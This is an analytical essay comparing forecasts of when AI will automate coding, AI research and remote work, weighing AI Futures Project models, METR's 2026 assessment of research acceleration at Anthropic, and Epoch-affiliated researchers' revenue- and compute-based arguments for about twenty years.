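Uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19). At five months per doubling, that is 21 months, from August 2026 to May 2028. Kokotajlo's final median was six months earlier because he used the full model, in which the doubling time gradually shrinks, and because he took the other methods into account.

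The method is much less sensitive to its final threshold than the time-horizon method is. The full model implies an uplift of 32x at AC, but Kokotajlo used 20x in the simple version because the full model doesn't allow for AI doing coding tasks less efficiently than people. Using 32x would add only 0.7 of a doubling, or three and a half months.

A reader commenting on the August update raised a more basic objection to the threshold, asking why any speedup, however large, should mean that a company could do without its programmers. A spreadsheet might let a bookkeeper work twenty times as fast, but the firm would still need the bookkeeper. A 20x speedup implies that people spend no more than a twentieth of the original time on a given amount of work, but what they do in that time might be indispensable. The group rules this out in its full model by assuming that AI will eventually be able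 to do every coding task, because the group considers a permanent human advantage unrealistic. That assumption is plausible, but evidence of rising uplift doesn't establish it.

### How much AI speeds up programmers

Kokotajlo's starting figure of 2x is a compromise between widely differing estimates. The highest came from Anthropic, which reported in April 2026 that it had polled 130 of its technical staff on Slack about a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. On average (geometric mean), they estimated that they were about 4x as productive as they would be without AI.

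The doubling time also came partly from Anthropic's surveys. In September 2025, 30 heavy users of its coding agent had reported a median uplift of 1.25x for an earlier model. Going from 1.25x to 4x in seven months means that uplift minus one doubled about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual rate of progress. Kokotajlo then chose five months, deferring in part to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Comparing the two surveys is risky because they covered different groups of staff, and the 1.25x figure is a median while the 4x figure is a mean.

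METR's experiment gave much lower figures. Starting in August 2025, 57 experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR (2026) randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. With AI, ten developers from an earlier METR study took 18% less time, an uplift of about 1.2x. The 47 new recruits took 4% less, or 1.04x. Both results are uncertain, and there may have been no speedup. In the earlier study, conducted in the first half of 2025, developers took 19% longer with AI.

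METR thinks the new figures are probably too low because many enthusiastic users of AI refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of the participants held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One participant avoided submitting jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without. These omissions would hide some of the largest gains, though the hidden gains may not be enormous. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the data with assumptions chosen to favour high speedups and still found a speedup of only about 20%.

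People also tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In the earlier study, the developers thought AI had sped them up by about 20%, but it had slowed them down by about as much. Anthropic's staff may have made the same mistake, though they were using a much stronger model than the developers had.

In a later survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) tried to reduce the exaggeration by asking how much AI increased the value of their work, as well as its speed. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an elaborate data dashboard much faster, even though the dashboard hardly matters. The median answer was 3x for speed, but only 1.4x to 2x for value, depending on the wording of the question. On one value question, respondents estimated 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and predicted 2.5x for March 2027. If uplift minus one doubled every five months, as Kokotajlo assumed,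 uplift would instead rise from 2x in March 2026 to above 6x in March 2027.

Greenblatt doubted the 4x figure in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. His own rough guess was 1.55x for Anthropic's technical work as a whole and 1.75x for research engineering. He said that if 4x were right, his median for AC would drop from four years away to about 1.3.

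Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's code output to estimate how much AI increases research output. Anthropic had reported that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Researchers also do work other than coding, so eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research. If coding used to take half their time, a standard economic formula gives an uplift of the square root of 8, or about 2.8x. Kwa's central estimate was lower, about 2.5x, because AI may write wordier code and researchers may build things they don't really need. Some of his colleagues at METR disagreed with the analysis.

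The rows show how much the date from the simple uplift calculation varies with the estimate used. They all count from August 2026 and keep Kokotajlo's threshold of 20x.

| Source of the starting uplift | Uplift now | Doubling time, in months | AC arrives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's staff survey | 4x | 3.5 | May 2027 |
| Kokotajlo's medians | 2x | 5 | May 2028 |
| METR's survey and the trend it implies | 2x | 6.9 | January 2029 |
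| METR's experiment, returning developers | 1.2x | 5 | May 2029 |
| METR's experiment, new recruits | 1.04x | 5 | April 2030 |

The bottom two rows are probably too pessimistic, since METR considers its figures too low and measured them on older models. The top row depends on staff judging their own productivity accurately. The rows span about three years, more than the whole change in Kokotajlo's median since December. The uplift method gives forecasters a clearer threshold, but they still need a reliable measurement of current uplift.

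### Scoring AI 2027 against events

Another way to forecast is to assume that events will follow *AI 2027* at a slower pace, and stretch its remaining dates to match. In February, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) divided actual progress on each measure by the progress the scenario had predicted. It found an overall pace of about 65% of the scenario's, a figure that Lifland and Kokotajlo still used in the April update.

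That figure depends on the method of averaging. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the scores by category to stop these from dominating. A plain average of the 15 would have been 75%. Individual scores were also debatable. Time horizons had grown at 104% of the predicted pace when compared with a typical path from the April 2025 model, but at 66% when compared with the path on the group's published graph, which contained an error.

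The weakest result was uplift, which scored only 17%, as the blog Second Thoughts pointed out. The blog argued that uplift was the most important part of the forecast because the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research. On this view, the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data-centre construction.

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied on the blog that the low score came mainly from a mistake about the starting point. Suppose forecasters believe uplift is 1.2x and predict 1.4x for the following year, but later learn that it was really 1.05x at the start and has risen to 1.23x. Measured from 1.2x, uplift has made only 15% of the predicted gain, although it has grown almost as quickly as they predicted. The blog's author accepted the clarification and corrected the post.

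The reply is fair, but a wrong starting point still matters. If AI was helping researchers less in 2025 than the forecasters thought, it had further to go before it could automate their work.

How far uplift was behind the scenario by mid-2026 depends on which estimate is used. The scenario had AI making software research progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, as Lifland recalled in AXRP's episode 50 (2026), and 1.9 times as fast by the end of the year. Greenblatt's rough formula converts faster researchers into faster progress, allowing for the limited supply of chips. His own estimate of a 1.55x researcher speedup gives progress about 1.3 times as fast, well behind the scenario, while Kwa's estimate of 2.5x gives about 1.7 times, close to schedule.

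In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate of the overall pace to about 75%, and in August the group gave a range of 70 to 90%. The group had also changed what it scored, among other things by dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025. One of these was that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, would rise from 72% to 85%, but it reached only 74.5%. Removing such a large miss raises the average, so the new range may exaggerate how much AI progress had sped up since February.

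The AI Futures Project calculated that AC would arrive in mid-2027 if the pace stayed at 75%. Its formula counts from April 2025 to the very beginning of 2027, when AC arrives in the scenario. Those 21 months become 28 at 75% speed, so AC arrives around the start of August 2027. But on the typical path that the group used to score time horizons, SC arrives in March 2027, and adjusting those 23 months in the same way gives late October. An earlier date for AC is defensible because AC is the easier milestone, but the group didn't explain why AC should come two months before SC.

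The calculation also omits an adjustment the group made in February because it expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which would delay later events more than earlier ones. At a 65% pace, simple division put full coding automation in late 2027, and the adjustment moved it to mid-2028. A similar adjustment in August would have moved AC beyond mid-2027.

### Whether the methods are independent

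Kokotajlo was struck that the methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue had given "basically the same answer, independently". He had chosen the settings for each without working out the dates in his head. The scenario also gave a similar answer: mid-2027 if events moved at 75% of its pace, and early 2028 at 60%. The agreement made him slightly more confident, and he set his median one month earlier than the model's to account for the scenario.

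The agreement between the three methods is some evidence for the dates, because the methods use different data. Benchmark tasks, staff surveys and company accounts could have produced dates a decade apart. However, the same few people, who already had dates in mind, chose the settings for all three methods, including how much horizon or revenue AC requires. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that it might have been unconsciously biased towards its existing views. Its forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing the settings, but Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift parameters.

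The three methods also share many components, including their projections of computing power and research staff, so a mistake in those projections would shift all three dates together. The same group wrote the scenario, with many of the same beliefs about how AI progress would unfold.

Lifland had access to the same evidence as Kokotajlo, but his final median for AC was more than two years later, partly because he again allowed for faults in the model and shortages of data. Their disagreement suggests that the evidence leaves a lot of room for judgement, even when one person's three methods agree. It would be a better test if a different forecaster set the parameters for each method without knowing the others' views.

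The forecasters were also much less certain than their medians suggest. Kokotajlo's 80% range for AC ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. Halstead, whose range ran from January 2027 to January 2050, thought the model was overconfident and lowered its probability of AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. He worried, among other things, that AI's honesty and judgement might improve more slowly than its technical skill, which would slow the growth of uplift.

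The August update also made progress after AC somewhat slower in the forecasting model, to account for the time a company needs to train a new AI model before it benefits from better algorithms. But Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened this later stage in their own forecasts. Even so, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave only a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029, as Lifland and colleagues recalled in November.

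## The November 2026 forecast that AI research will be automated in 2027

On 10 November 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-authors all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo had given even odds of SAR arriving before 2029. The biggest reason for the new forecasts was a report on the pace of research at Anthropic, which METR had published on 5 November.

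### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's staff did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though it accepts free use of their models.

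Anthropic was allowed to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this was to protect information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its broadest conclusions and say where those conclusions depended on redacted material. Outsiders can therefore check only part of the argument, and METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway.

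METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, where the instructions are clear and someone can check the answer. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3x or 3x.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Since October 2025, scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made roughly two years of progress in one. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny relays two explanations from METR for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to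 benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Anthropic had reached a similar estimate. In August it said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version of that document. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2x. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a figure above 2x plausible. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the indicators in the private version. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but both organisations used Anthropic's data.

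METR also guessed that AI was causing most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but much less sure of the 80% figure. It thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025.

### What a 1.7x acceleration means

Lifland and colleagues estimate from METR's figures that AI is speeding up overall progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. The estimate attributes 80% of a 2x acceleration to AI, which gives 2 to the power 0.8, or 1.74. Applying the 80% to the exponent makes sense because speedups multiply, so 1.74x from AI and 1.15x from everything else produce 2x. Assigning AI 80% of the extra speed would instead give 1.8x.

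The choice of formula matters far less than the uncertainty in METR's inputs. With AI's share fixed at 80%, METR's range of 1.3x to 3x becomes 1.2x to 2.4x, and the 1.4x for all developers becomes 1.3x.

Even so, 1.7x is large, because it describes the speed of overall AI progress rather than the productivity of staff. Karthik Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) uses Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55, multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. If AI makes staff 1.7 times as productive but they have the same chips for their experiments, software improves only 1.34 times as fast (1.7^0.55 = 1.34). AI progress also comes from training on more chips. If software accounts for half of AI progress, as Lifland and Jurkovic assumed in April 2025, overall progress speeds up by just 1.17x.

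A 1.7x speedup in overall progress would require software to improve 2.4 times as fast, which would require staff to be nearly five times as productive. By Tadepalli's own calculation, even making each researcher seven times as fast would speed up overall progress by only about 1.6x.

These conversions help explain why Lifland and colleagues consider 1.7x five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In the scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, which is less than 2.4x. But in February, uplift had been the furthest behind schedule of all the group's measures.

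### The methods and their dates

The November update applied six methods to the new evidence.

| Method | Date for SAR |
| --- | --- |
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match a 1.7x acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the uplift that each ECI point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027, if there is a software-only singularity |
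| Growth in the automation of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Growth in the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date comes from the AI Futures Model, which simulates many possible futures, each with different settings. Lifland and colleagues kept their existing settings and discarded every simulation that did not match METR's estimate. In the remaining simulations, the median arrival date for SAR was February 2027. In a typical one, AI was already about as good as a median human researcher at choosing experiments, a skill called research taste, by September 2026. When the group also required the acceleration to have been only 1.2x in May 2026, SAR came later, because most of the simulations that reached 1.7x by November had been growing faster than that.

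The straight-line method simplifies the same model by assuming that research taste keeps improving at its recent pace and that further automation does not speed this up. It gives July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in the settings. This is probably the most informative result in the table, because it reaches 2027 without assuming that AI progress will speed itself up.

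The ECI method starts from the observation that each extra point on the index must recently have added more uplift than the one before. If staff have reported their uplift accurately, extending the trend puts SAR in December 2027. If AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, all of the growth in uplift must have happened since then, so the trend is steeper and SAR arrives in July 2027.

Anthropic has also published a graph of how many of its research tasks AI performs at each level of automation. Extending the graph's trend puts the automation of AI research in late 2027. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that AI companies should publicly track the share of research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how each company divides up its compute.

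The latest date relies on what staff say about their own productivity. Lifland and colleagues think an exponential curve may be too cautious and the staff too optimistic, so the errors could partly cancel out.

Five of the six methods can give a date in 2027, but they are less independent of one another than the August methods were. Nearly every November method started from METR's estimate of acceleration at one company, Anthropic, or from Anthropic's internal figures. If Anthropic is unusual, or if the true acceleration is 1.3x, most of the dates in the table would move later.

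The authors' own forecasts closely follow the methods. All the authors expect SAR in 2027, assuming nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development. Their estimates of the chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028 range from 35 to 65%, so the most confident authors' medians for TED-AI are no later than the end of 2027. In April, Kokotajlo's median was around mid-2029 and Lifland's was around mid-2033.

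Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, thought they had gone a little too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the probability of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but said he would be surprised if nothing close to it had arrived by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows down. He also wondered why anyone had needed METR's report to change their mind, when Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months.

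### Why the AI Futures Model missed it

Under the August model, an acceleration this large was very unlikely. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, it gave a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7x or more in November.

Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake in both the model's settings and its structure, but they described the analysis as highly preliminary and came to no strong conclusions. One of their leading candidates was the effect of AI that is close to the Automated Coder milestone but has not reached it. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, was also unsure of the cause. Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) lists possibilities that include stronger coding uplift than expected and AI that is better at research itself.

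If AI is already a good judge of experiments, it has little left to learn before it reaches SAR. If it is mainly writing code very quickly, the acceleration could level off once coding stops being the slow part of research, and the company would still need people to decide what to try next.

The miss also makes the February 2027 date hard to trust. Filtering kept only the rare simulations that reached 1.7x, fewer than one in 25 with Kokotajlo's settings. These simulations share an unusual combination of settings that produced rapid progress, but that combination may not be why progress was actually so fast, so the group was right to treat the filtered model as one method among several.

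There is a simpler explanation for part of the surprise, which is that AI may not have sped up progress by 1.7x.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) largely endorsed METR's findings and showed that AI's help to researchers could explain the whole acceleration. He changed his mind within weeks, mainly because of chips.

METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation, but not faster growth in experimental compute, the chips that researchers use to test their ideas. In Greenblatt's model, if Anthropic had twice as much experimental compute as expected from its earlier trend, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. AI and all other causes would then account for the remaining factor of about 1.6.

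Tadepalli thinks such an increase is extremely likely. When researchers become more productive, each of them can use more chips, so the company has good reason to supply them. He argues that it would be "crazy" for Anthropic to see its researchers speed up dramatically and not do this. In his follow-up, he estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once the extra compute is taken into account. AI's contribution to a 2x acceleration would then be below 1.41x, the square root of 2.

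Public data on Anthropic's spending are compatible with this but do not settle it. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of almost $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. Anthropic clearly had many more chips for its researchers, but it also needed chips to serve its customers, and a three-year average cannot show whether experimental compute rose above its trend after October 2025. METR saw internal data that Tadepalli did not and may have had good reasons for its 80%, but outsiders cannot check them because of the redactions.

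AI may also have caused the extra spending on experiments at Anthropic, by making researchers productive enough to justify it, but that doesn't support the forecast. An acceleration that needs ever more chips can continue only as fast as companies can buy them. The need for more chips also suggests that today's AI is contributing less skill than 1.7x implies, and so is further from replacing the researchers.

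Tadepalli's other main doubt is about the productivity figures. Anthropic's staff had reported their uplift by adding emoji reactions to informal polls on Slack, and by October 2026 the reported figure had reached 12x. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but the polls made a large AI contribution look believable. Tadepalli calculated that if the uplift were even 7x, Anthropic would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers, or lose 91% of its experimental compute, than give up its best AI models.

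The 98% figure is so high because people working side by side duplicate effort and wait for one another. If a team has to be 49 times as large to work seven times as fast, then one researcher at seven times the speed is worth 49 at normal speed. The compute figure comes from Greenblatt's formula, in which making labour seven times as effective makes software progress 2.9 times as fast. A company would have to lose about 91% of its experimental compute to cancel that out.

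OpenAI had asked its own researchers a similar question. The median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. Under the same assumptions, either answer implies a labour speedup of only about 1.3x, which would make overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. Because the comparison was with GPT-5.2, the answers leave out whatever help that model already gave. The OpenAI researchers also work at a different company. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be slightly higher than 1.3x.

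He attributes the exaggeration to people remembering their best days. He wrote his own review of METR's report in eight hours and thinks it would have taken a full working week without AI, a 5x speedup, but AI doesn't speed up most of his work that much. He also suspects that people who readily report being 12 times as productive would hesitate to claim the equivalent 1,100% increase.

Tadepalli sees a further reason for doubt in Google DeepMind's progress. Its Gemini 4 models had caught up with much of the competition by November, although its published results on research automation looked closer to OpenAI's than to Anthropic's. If help from AI now decided which company was ahead, a company with less of it should have been falling behind. This is weaker evidence than the OpenAI survey because the models a company releases may be well behind the ones it uses internally, and Tadepalli acknowledges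 that DeepMind's internal models may still trail its competitors'.

The acceleration is real despite these objections, and Tadepalli accepts that AI explains some of it. But the objections lower the 1.7x figure towards 1.4x or less. The SAR forecasts depend heavily on that figure, so "probably in 2027" seems too confident, though a date before the end of the decade is still easy to defend.

### From automated AI research to automated remote work

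Even if SAR arrives in 2027, no AI will yet be known to be able to do a remote accountant's job. How long that remains true depends on how long it takes to get from SAR to TED-AI.

Lifland and colleagues expect the gap between SAR and TED-AI to be short. SAR would almost certainly have to come first, so their forecasts for the two imply how likely TED-AI is to follow by a given date. For example, a 70% chance of SAR by the end of 2027 and a 35% chance of TED-AI by then would imply that, if SAR arrives by the end of 2027, TED-AI has about a 50% chance of doing so too.

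They expect this because a company could use its AI researchers to build better ones, a process called recursive self-improvement. In the AI Futures Model, whatever speeds up AI research also brings TED-AI closer. Mowshowitz doubts the 2027 date for SAR but agrees that TED-AI would quickly follow SAR.

Tadepalli points out that METR's evidence has no bearing on this assumption. METR studied how fast AI was automating AI research at one company. People who expect a long wait for TED-AI usually think that something outside AI research will hold it up, such as a shortage of data from other fields. A coding agent can practise on millions of problems and run its code to check it. There is no equally easy way to check whether an AI chose the right words for a client frightened by a letter from the tax office. Someone could accept all of METR's figures and still expect an obstacle of this kind.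 Tadepalli finds one plausible but doesn't claim to have studied the question closely.

Data from AI companies suggest that even their own work is messier than the benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the time horizons predicted from ECI scores with OpenAI and Google data on the tasks their AI completes in real use. At an 80% success rate, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

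Dwarkesh Patel has given the most detailed argument that progress in AI research will spread to other work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) observes that general methods have often come from narrow problems. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it turned out to also be good at predicting text and generating images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and these models are now useful in many other fields.

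Patel responds to the objection about data by arguing that machine-learning researchers already do most of the work of improving it. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs. The data had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate synthetic text, and neither required expertise in any other field. An AI that could do machine-learning research could presumably do the same. Patel expects such an AI to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

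The study makes a general shortage of data look less serious, but it concerns pre-training, in which a model learns from large collections of text. Much of what an accountant knows about handling clients never gets written down, so there may be little text to filter. Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, argued that before an AI can improve at a vague task, someone has to turn the task into a score that the AI can't cheat. Wu thinks this is most of the work of building AGI. Patel suggests some general scores, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. These would help researchers find better learning methods, but an AI that learns quickly would still need something to learn the accountant's job from.

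Patel admits that progress has been uneven so far. He says AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that a model that can solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, still can't edit his videos.

Research might also fail to keep accelerating. Davidson breaks the feedback loop into three links: better AI provides more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. METR's report made him much more confident in the first link, because Anthropic seemed to have gained a great deal of labour from about two years' worth of progress on the index. He became only slightly more confident in the second. The report is evidence against the extreme view that extra labour is nearly useless without faster growth in compute, but not against the more moderate view that a shortage of chips will cap the speedup at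 several times today's pace. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales of training, so research on a fixed stock of chips would not reveal them. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and Anthropic had redacted its analysis of several potential bottlenecks.

Davidson thinks the loop could still turn out either strong enough for a software-only singularity or too weak, and he is less bullish than the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree most on this point. Davidson's uncertainty also weakens one of the group's six methods, since his simple model gives 2027 only if the loop is strong enough. Even without a software-only singularity, he expects automated AI research to make progress much faster than it is today. The accountant's job would then last longer than the November forecast suggests, but perhaps not decades longer.

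## The case for about twenty years, as Epoch-affiliated researchers made it in 2025

Erdil's argument for a much longer wait starts with what customers pay for AI. In the April 2025 essay, Erdil criticizes people who expect full automation of remote work within a few years for extrapolating a vague sense of how impressive AI is. Nobody knows how impressive an AI must be to do every remote job. The share of US income that goes to workers is easier to measure, but extending its trend would put full automation a century or more away. Erdil thinks revenue is the most reliable trend to extend, particularly NVIDIA's, because the company sells chips to AI labs and large technology companies and publishes its accounts every quarter.

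### From revenue to a date

Erdil first estimates how much revenue fully automating remote work would bring in. Wages make up about 60% of US output, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, which suggests $30 trillion worldwide. Erdil lowers this to $20 trillion because most other countries have fewer remote jobs. If NVIDIA's revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. He therefore considers full automation within ten years plausible and gives it a 30% chance.

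Erdil's median is later because he expects growth to slow. Since early 2023, NVIDIA's annualised revenue had grown linearly, by about $20 billion every quarter. At that rate, reaching $20 trillion would take about 250 years, which he considers much too pessimistic. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. Following that precedent, Erdil assumes growth between linear and exponential, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

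A rough calculation shows how much slowing growth delays the date. Suppose revenue starts at $100 billion, about what the world spent on NVIDIA's GPUs in 2024, and takes a year to double the first time. If growth doesn't slow, revenue reaches $20 trillion in 7.6 years. If the growth rate falls by 30% per doubling, each doubling takes 1.43 times as long as the one before, and reaching $20 trillion takes about 33 years. A fall of about 22% per doubling gives twenty years. A fall of 10% gives only 11, so Erdil's claim that any slowdown at all would give a multi-decade forecast is too strong.

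Critics also questioned the $20 trillion threshold. That is roughly what people earn for the work now, and AI companies might capture only a tenth of the value, or $2 trillion. Their combined revenue was about $20 billion a year and tripling annually. At that rate, it would reach $2 trillion in a little over four years. The table combines each side's threshold with each side's growth path.

| Revenue at the start of 2025 | Revenue needed | Years with no slowdown | Years if growth falls 30% per doubling |
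| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NVIDIA: $100 billion, doubling every year | $20 trillion | 8 | 33 |
| NVIDIA: $100 billion, doubling every year | $2 trillion | 4 | 9 |
| AI companies: $20 billion, tripling every year | $2 trillion | 4 | 14 |

Someone who accepts Erdil's full slowdown can therefore still expect full automation within 9 to 14 years. The critic who proposed the $2 trillion threshold also thought a slowdown was more likely than not. The choice between the thresholds depends on how cheap AI labour will be. If running an AI accountant costs almost as much as a human accountant earns, AI revenue has to get close to the present wage bill before AI does all the work.

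### Skills that people find easy

Erdil and Besiroglu also expected slow progress because of the kind of skills AI lacked. Moravec's paradox is the observation that AI tends to master things people find hard, such as chess, before things they find easy, such as picking up a cup. Besiroglu told Patel that evolution explains this. People have played chess for only a tiny part of human history, and skill at it hardly affected survival, so evolution never made human brains efficient at it. Evolution has been improving movement, perception and the pursuit of goals for far longer, so human performance in those areas is harder to match.

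Erdil told Barnett that the range of human ability in a skill is a clue to how much evolution has optimized it. Getting computers from the level of an average chess club player to that of a world champion took roughly a 100,000-fold improvement in computing power and software. People's brains differ far less than that, so the gap suggests that evolution did little to optimize humans for chess. By contrast, nearly everyone can carry out a simple plan and notice when it isn't working. Employers take that ability for granted and interview for rarer ones, so people easily forget how much of a job depends on it.

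Erdil's favourite example was Claude playing the video game *Pokémon Red*. The model had been trained on many guides to the game and could probably have told a player how to get out of the Mount Moon cave, yet it spent days stuck there. In another test, a model had to find a password in one of a numbered set of files and paid a dollar for each command. The instructions said that if a file was empty, every file with a lower number was empty too. The password therefore had to be in the last file, but even models trained for complex reasoning opened files at random. Erdil thought this reasoning was closer to everyday work than a mathematics problem is. The puzzle was also short, so a longer memory would not have helped.

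Patel replied that reasoning had also looked very hard until companies added it to existing models with a small amount of extra training, and that agency might turn out to be just as easy. He also said that extending METR's time-horizon trend would bring AI to tasks of a month or more by about 2030. Erdil answered that METR's tasks were self-contained and had clear measures of success, whereas a researcher works from vague instructions in a large codebase. Besiroglu added that reasoning looked easy only in hindsight, because it depended on years of work on chips, data and language models.

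Patel also used Moravec's paradox against them, arguing that if long-term planning is what separates people from other animals, it evolved recently and AI should master it quickly. Erdil thought that animals already had many of the skills a worker needs, including some ability to pursue long-term goals, and that people had pulled ahead mainly because language and culture let them learn from one another. His answer is reasonable, but the paradox is still a poor guide to when AI will master a skill, because nobody can say with much confidence how old a skill like managing a client's accounts is in evolutionary terms.

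Besiroglu's count of past breakthroughs is more useful for estimating timing. In about ten years, AI learned to play complex games, then to use language, then to reason, write code and do mathematics. That is about one major ability every three years. If automating remote work requires three more, such as agency, coherence over long tasks and a full understanding of images and sound, a simple extrapolation gives nine years.

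But training compute had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude over the same decade, or about three for each new ability. Besiroglu thought it could grow by only three or four more before data centres and chip factories took up a considerable share of the world's output. That would be enough for one more ability fairly soon, but the others would require a bigger economy, cheaper chips or better ideas. This is probably the clearest explanation of why Erdil and Besiroglu forecast two decades rather than one. Their forecast depends heavily on the number of missing abilities, which Erdil suspected was larger than it looked because each advance had exposed new weaknesses.

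Erdil told Barnett that the next five years were the most likely five-year period for human-level AI to arrive, because compute was growing so quickly and would later slow down. But he gave it only about a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and spread the remaining probability over many decades.

### Enough chips to replace people

Erdil also reached an estimate of twenty years by counting chips. He expected AI's speed advantage to shrink as AI took on more of the tasks people do well. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about a thousand times faster at translation, but OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, was less than ten times faster than a person. Agents also used a lot of computation for each action. So he assumed that the first AI systems able to do all remote work would need at least as much computing power as the brains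 of the people they replaced.

Erdil estimates that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second. At the end of 2024, all of NVIDIA's data-centre chips together could perform about 4 × 10^21 operations per second, equivalent to only 4 million brains. If chips keep getting cheaper at the current rate, $10 trillion a year would buy 10^26 operations per second by 2045, about ten times the total for everyone alive. Erdil treats 2045 as a sensible default date for AI's work to become more important to the economy than people's.

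The tenfold margin is less generous than it looks, because $10 trillion a year is an enormous amount to spend, and a tenth of it would buy only enough chips to match the world's brains. But Erdil counts everyone's brain, including children's, farmers' and nurses', though his milestone concerns only remote workers. If one person in ten had a remote job, AI would need a tenth as many chips. At the steady growth rate his figures imply, the milestone would then arrive four or five years earlier.

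He also cited revenue per chip as evidence that AI was no more productive than people. AI companies earned only about $10,000 a year for each H100, a common NVIDIA chip with roughly the computing power he attributes to a brain. This is close to the world's annual output per person, and it had not grown since ChatGPT came out, although the models had improved a lot. Critics replied that competition ties the price of computation to the cost of chips, so a low price is weak evidence of how useful the computation is. Matching a brain's computing power cost around $2 an hour, much less than an American worker.

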